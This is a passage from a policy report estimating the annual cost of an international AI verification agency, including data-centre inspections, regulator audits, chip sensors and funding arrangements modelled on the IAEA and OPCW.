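The low case assumes 160 inspectors with one support worker each, because the compute accounts unit would already employ most of the analysts. At $250,000 a post, the 320 staff cost $80 million a year. The high case assumes 308 inspectors with two support workers each, close to the IAEA's ratio. At $500,000 a post, the 924 staff cost $462 million a year, and resident teams at the 20 largest sites bring the total to $572 million.

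Both cases involve 3,200 journeys a year, which cost $16 million at $5,000 each.

The estimate includes $5–29 million for the inspectors' cameras, seals and instruments. The high figure is what the IAEA spends from its regular budget on providing and developing instruments. The inspectors also need a guarded cluster on which to rerun companies' jobs. Renting 200 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each would cost $5 million, and renting 1,000 would cost $26 million. A cluster that two rival governments both trusted would probably cost more, since neither would be happy with rented machines.

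The cluster would do the job of the IAEA's laboratories, which cost €12.6 million a year. The IAEA limits that cost by sending about 80% of its environmental samples to outside laboratories, which it can do because an anonymous dust sample reveals little. A training job contains the company's code, so an AI inspectorate would have to do nearly all its reruns itself.

In total, inspections would cost $106–643 million a year.

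### The cost of regulator audits and compute accounts

Auditing national regulators is cheap because there are few of them. Suppose five auditors each spend eight weeks on an audit, with two weeks on site and six preparing and writing. That is 1,600 hours, or one full-time post. In the low case, auditors visit each of the ten NAAIMES members every two years, which takes five posts. Three people run the programme, and five analysts handle incidents that a government has failed to report. In the high case, teams of ten visit every member every year, ten people run the programme, and ten analysts handle incidents.

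The auditors would also pay outside testers to repeat one test from each regulator, at $100,000 to $1 million per test. Each regulator would assign between half a post and two posts to answering questions. With travel, this comes to $5–39 million a year.

The IAEA's budget suggests that the lower part of the range is realistic. Its work on the effectiveness of nuclear regulators, which includes peer reviews and help for countries new to nuclear power, would cost about $5.3 million in 2026. More than half of that has no regular funding.

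The cost of the compute accounts unit is harder to estimate, because much of its equipment doesn't exist yet. The unit might have 40 to 120 staff and cost $10–60 million a year. The IAEA's closest equivalent is information analysis, which compares states' reports with measurements, satellite images and open sources. The IAEA spends about $17 million a year on this, and would need about $23 million to include the work it can't yet fund.

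The cost of the sensors depends on the number of chips, not the number of buildings. If 50 chips share a rack, the world's 20.2 million chips fill about 400,000 racks. One sensor per rack, at a guessed price of $200 to $1,000 each and replaced every four years, would cost $20–100 million a year. The first year would cost four times as much, because every rack would need a sensor at once. Four years may be too long, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues reckon that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. Replacing the sensors every two years would double their yearly cost.

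Developing the sensors would be a separate expense, estimated at $10–50 million a year. The IAEA budgets only €2.8 million a year for developing instruments, but it is improving tools that already work. Technicians would make 400 to 1,600 trips to fit and repair the sensors, adding $2–8 million. In total, the unit would cost $42–218 million a year. The CTBTO's spending on its stations falls within that range.

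| Annual cost, $ million | Regulator audits | Compute accounts unit | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| International staff | 3–20 | 10–60 | 80–572 |
| National regulators' time | 1–8 | – | – |
| Equipment, computing and development | 1–10 | 30–150 | 10–55 |
| Travel | 0–1 | 2–8 | 16 |
| **Total** | **5–39** | **42–218** | **106–643** |

### What the companies would pay

Inspected companies have costs that no agency's budget includes. If a company employee accompanied each inspector, 16,000 inspector-days would occupy 80 full-time employees and cost $16–32 million a year at ordinary salaries.

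Stopping the chips during inspections would cost far more. At $3 per chip per hour, a data centre with 100,000 chips loses $300,000 of computing every hour it is idle. If each of the 800 visits in the first example stopped the chips for one hour, the industry would lose $240 million a year, more than the low estimate for the inspections. If each visit stopped them for a day, it would lose $5.8 billion a year.

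The agency should therefore design its inspections so that the chips keep running, even if this makes its work slower or its equipment more expensive. Spending an extra $10 million on cameras that can read serial numbers in a working rack would pay for itself if it saved two and a half minutes per visit. Companies will oppose any treaty that ignores the cost of stopping their chips, and their objection would be fair.

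### Starting with 70 people

Few proposals for an international AI agency specify its size. One that does comes from Mark Robinson, a science diplomacy adviser at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. RegulatingAI Podcast's *Why the World Needs an International AI Agency* (2025) reports that he would start with around 70 staff and let the agency grow as it gained credibility. The agency could follow an agreement between the United States and China, possibly by 2028, on AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

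Seventy staff would cost about $18–35 million a year. If the share of inspectors were the same as in the IAEA's safeguards department, 22 of the 70 would be inspectors. They could carry out the programme in the first example at 14 to 27 sites, depending on how many days each inspector spent in the field. That would be a useful trial but a weak check on two large countries.

The same 70 people could do the low-case versions of both the regulator audits and the compute accounts, which together need 53 posts, leaving 17 for trial inspections. This seems a better use of a small agency, because it would cover every member from the start and its staff would learn which sites were worth inspecting before the agency had to hire people to inspect them.

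### Members that pay late or pay less

Governments often give an inspectorate more work and then hold down its budget. The IAEA's members gave it no increase for 2026, although the agreed price adjustment would have added 3.8%. G-77's *The Agency's Draft Budget Update for 2027* (2026), a statement for a large group of developing countries and China, complains that the 2027 draft would again omit the adjustment. The OPCW's 2026 budget covers 210 industrial inspections. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) says 241 was the established number before the pandemic and urges the organisation to return to it.

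Some members don't pay what they have agreed to. The EU told the IAEA's members that €124.2 million of their contributions was unpaid, nearly a third of the total due for 2025. At the OPCW, 32 states were in arrears in November 2025.

Voluntary payments fill part of the gap, but they give the donors influence. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes governments that insisted on a small regular budget and then paid extra for the programmes they cared about. The United States has long been a major voluntary donor, and China has become a significant one. These two countries would also have the most data centres for an AI inspectorate to inspect. Either could weaken the inspections by letting a voluntary payment lapse, without refusing inspectors entry.

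Members should therefore pay for inspections through compulsory contributions that rise with prices, and keep voluntary contributions for research and training. They should also save for the agency's future obligations. The IAEA pays for its retired staff's health insurance out of each year's budget, and by the end of 2023 it had promised €409 million that it had no savings to cover.

### The total for each division

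Each division includes the cost of the one before it. The first row is the estimate for the work left to national agencies.

| Division | What it adds | Added cost, $ million a year | Total, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-only | Joint work by national agencies | 25–142 | 25–142 |
| Network plus regulator audits | Auditors, and analysts who question silent governments | 5–39 | 30–181 |
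| Network plus compute accounts | Sensors, and a unit to check declarations | 42–218 | 72–399 |
| Network plus inspectorate | Inspections of 200 sites | 106–643 | 178–1,042 |

On-site verification adds the most cost, about 60% of the full total in both cases, followed by compute accounting. Regulator audits add so little that cost is a poor reason to leave them out, and a government that objects to them is probably objecting to what the auditors might find.

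The high total for the full inspectorate is six times the low total, partly because the cost of a post doubles between the two cases and partly because the number of field days roughly halves. The number of sites affects the total more than either, but it is the same in both cases. With 2,000 sites on the original schedule, even the low estimate for inspections would approach $1 billion.

The full total comes to between $9 and $52 a year for each of the world's frontier AI chips, a tiny fraction of what such chips cost. Governments could collect the money from owners as a yearly fee on each chip, which would also give owners a reason to keep their register entries accurate. The fee would give dishonest owners one more reason to leave chips out, though $52 is trivial beside the other reasons for hiding them.

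The OPCW provides a small precedent for making the inspected party pay. It charges states for some of the cost of verifying their chemical weapons and the destruction of those weapons, and expects about €248,000 from this in 2026. For AI, each government should collect the fee from its companies and pass it on as part of its compulsory contribution, because inspectors paid directly by the companies would lose some of the independence they are hired for.
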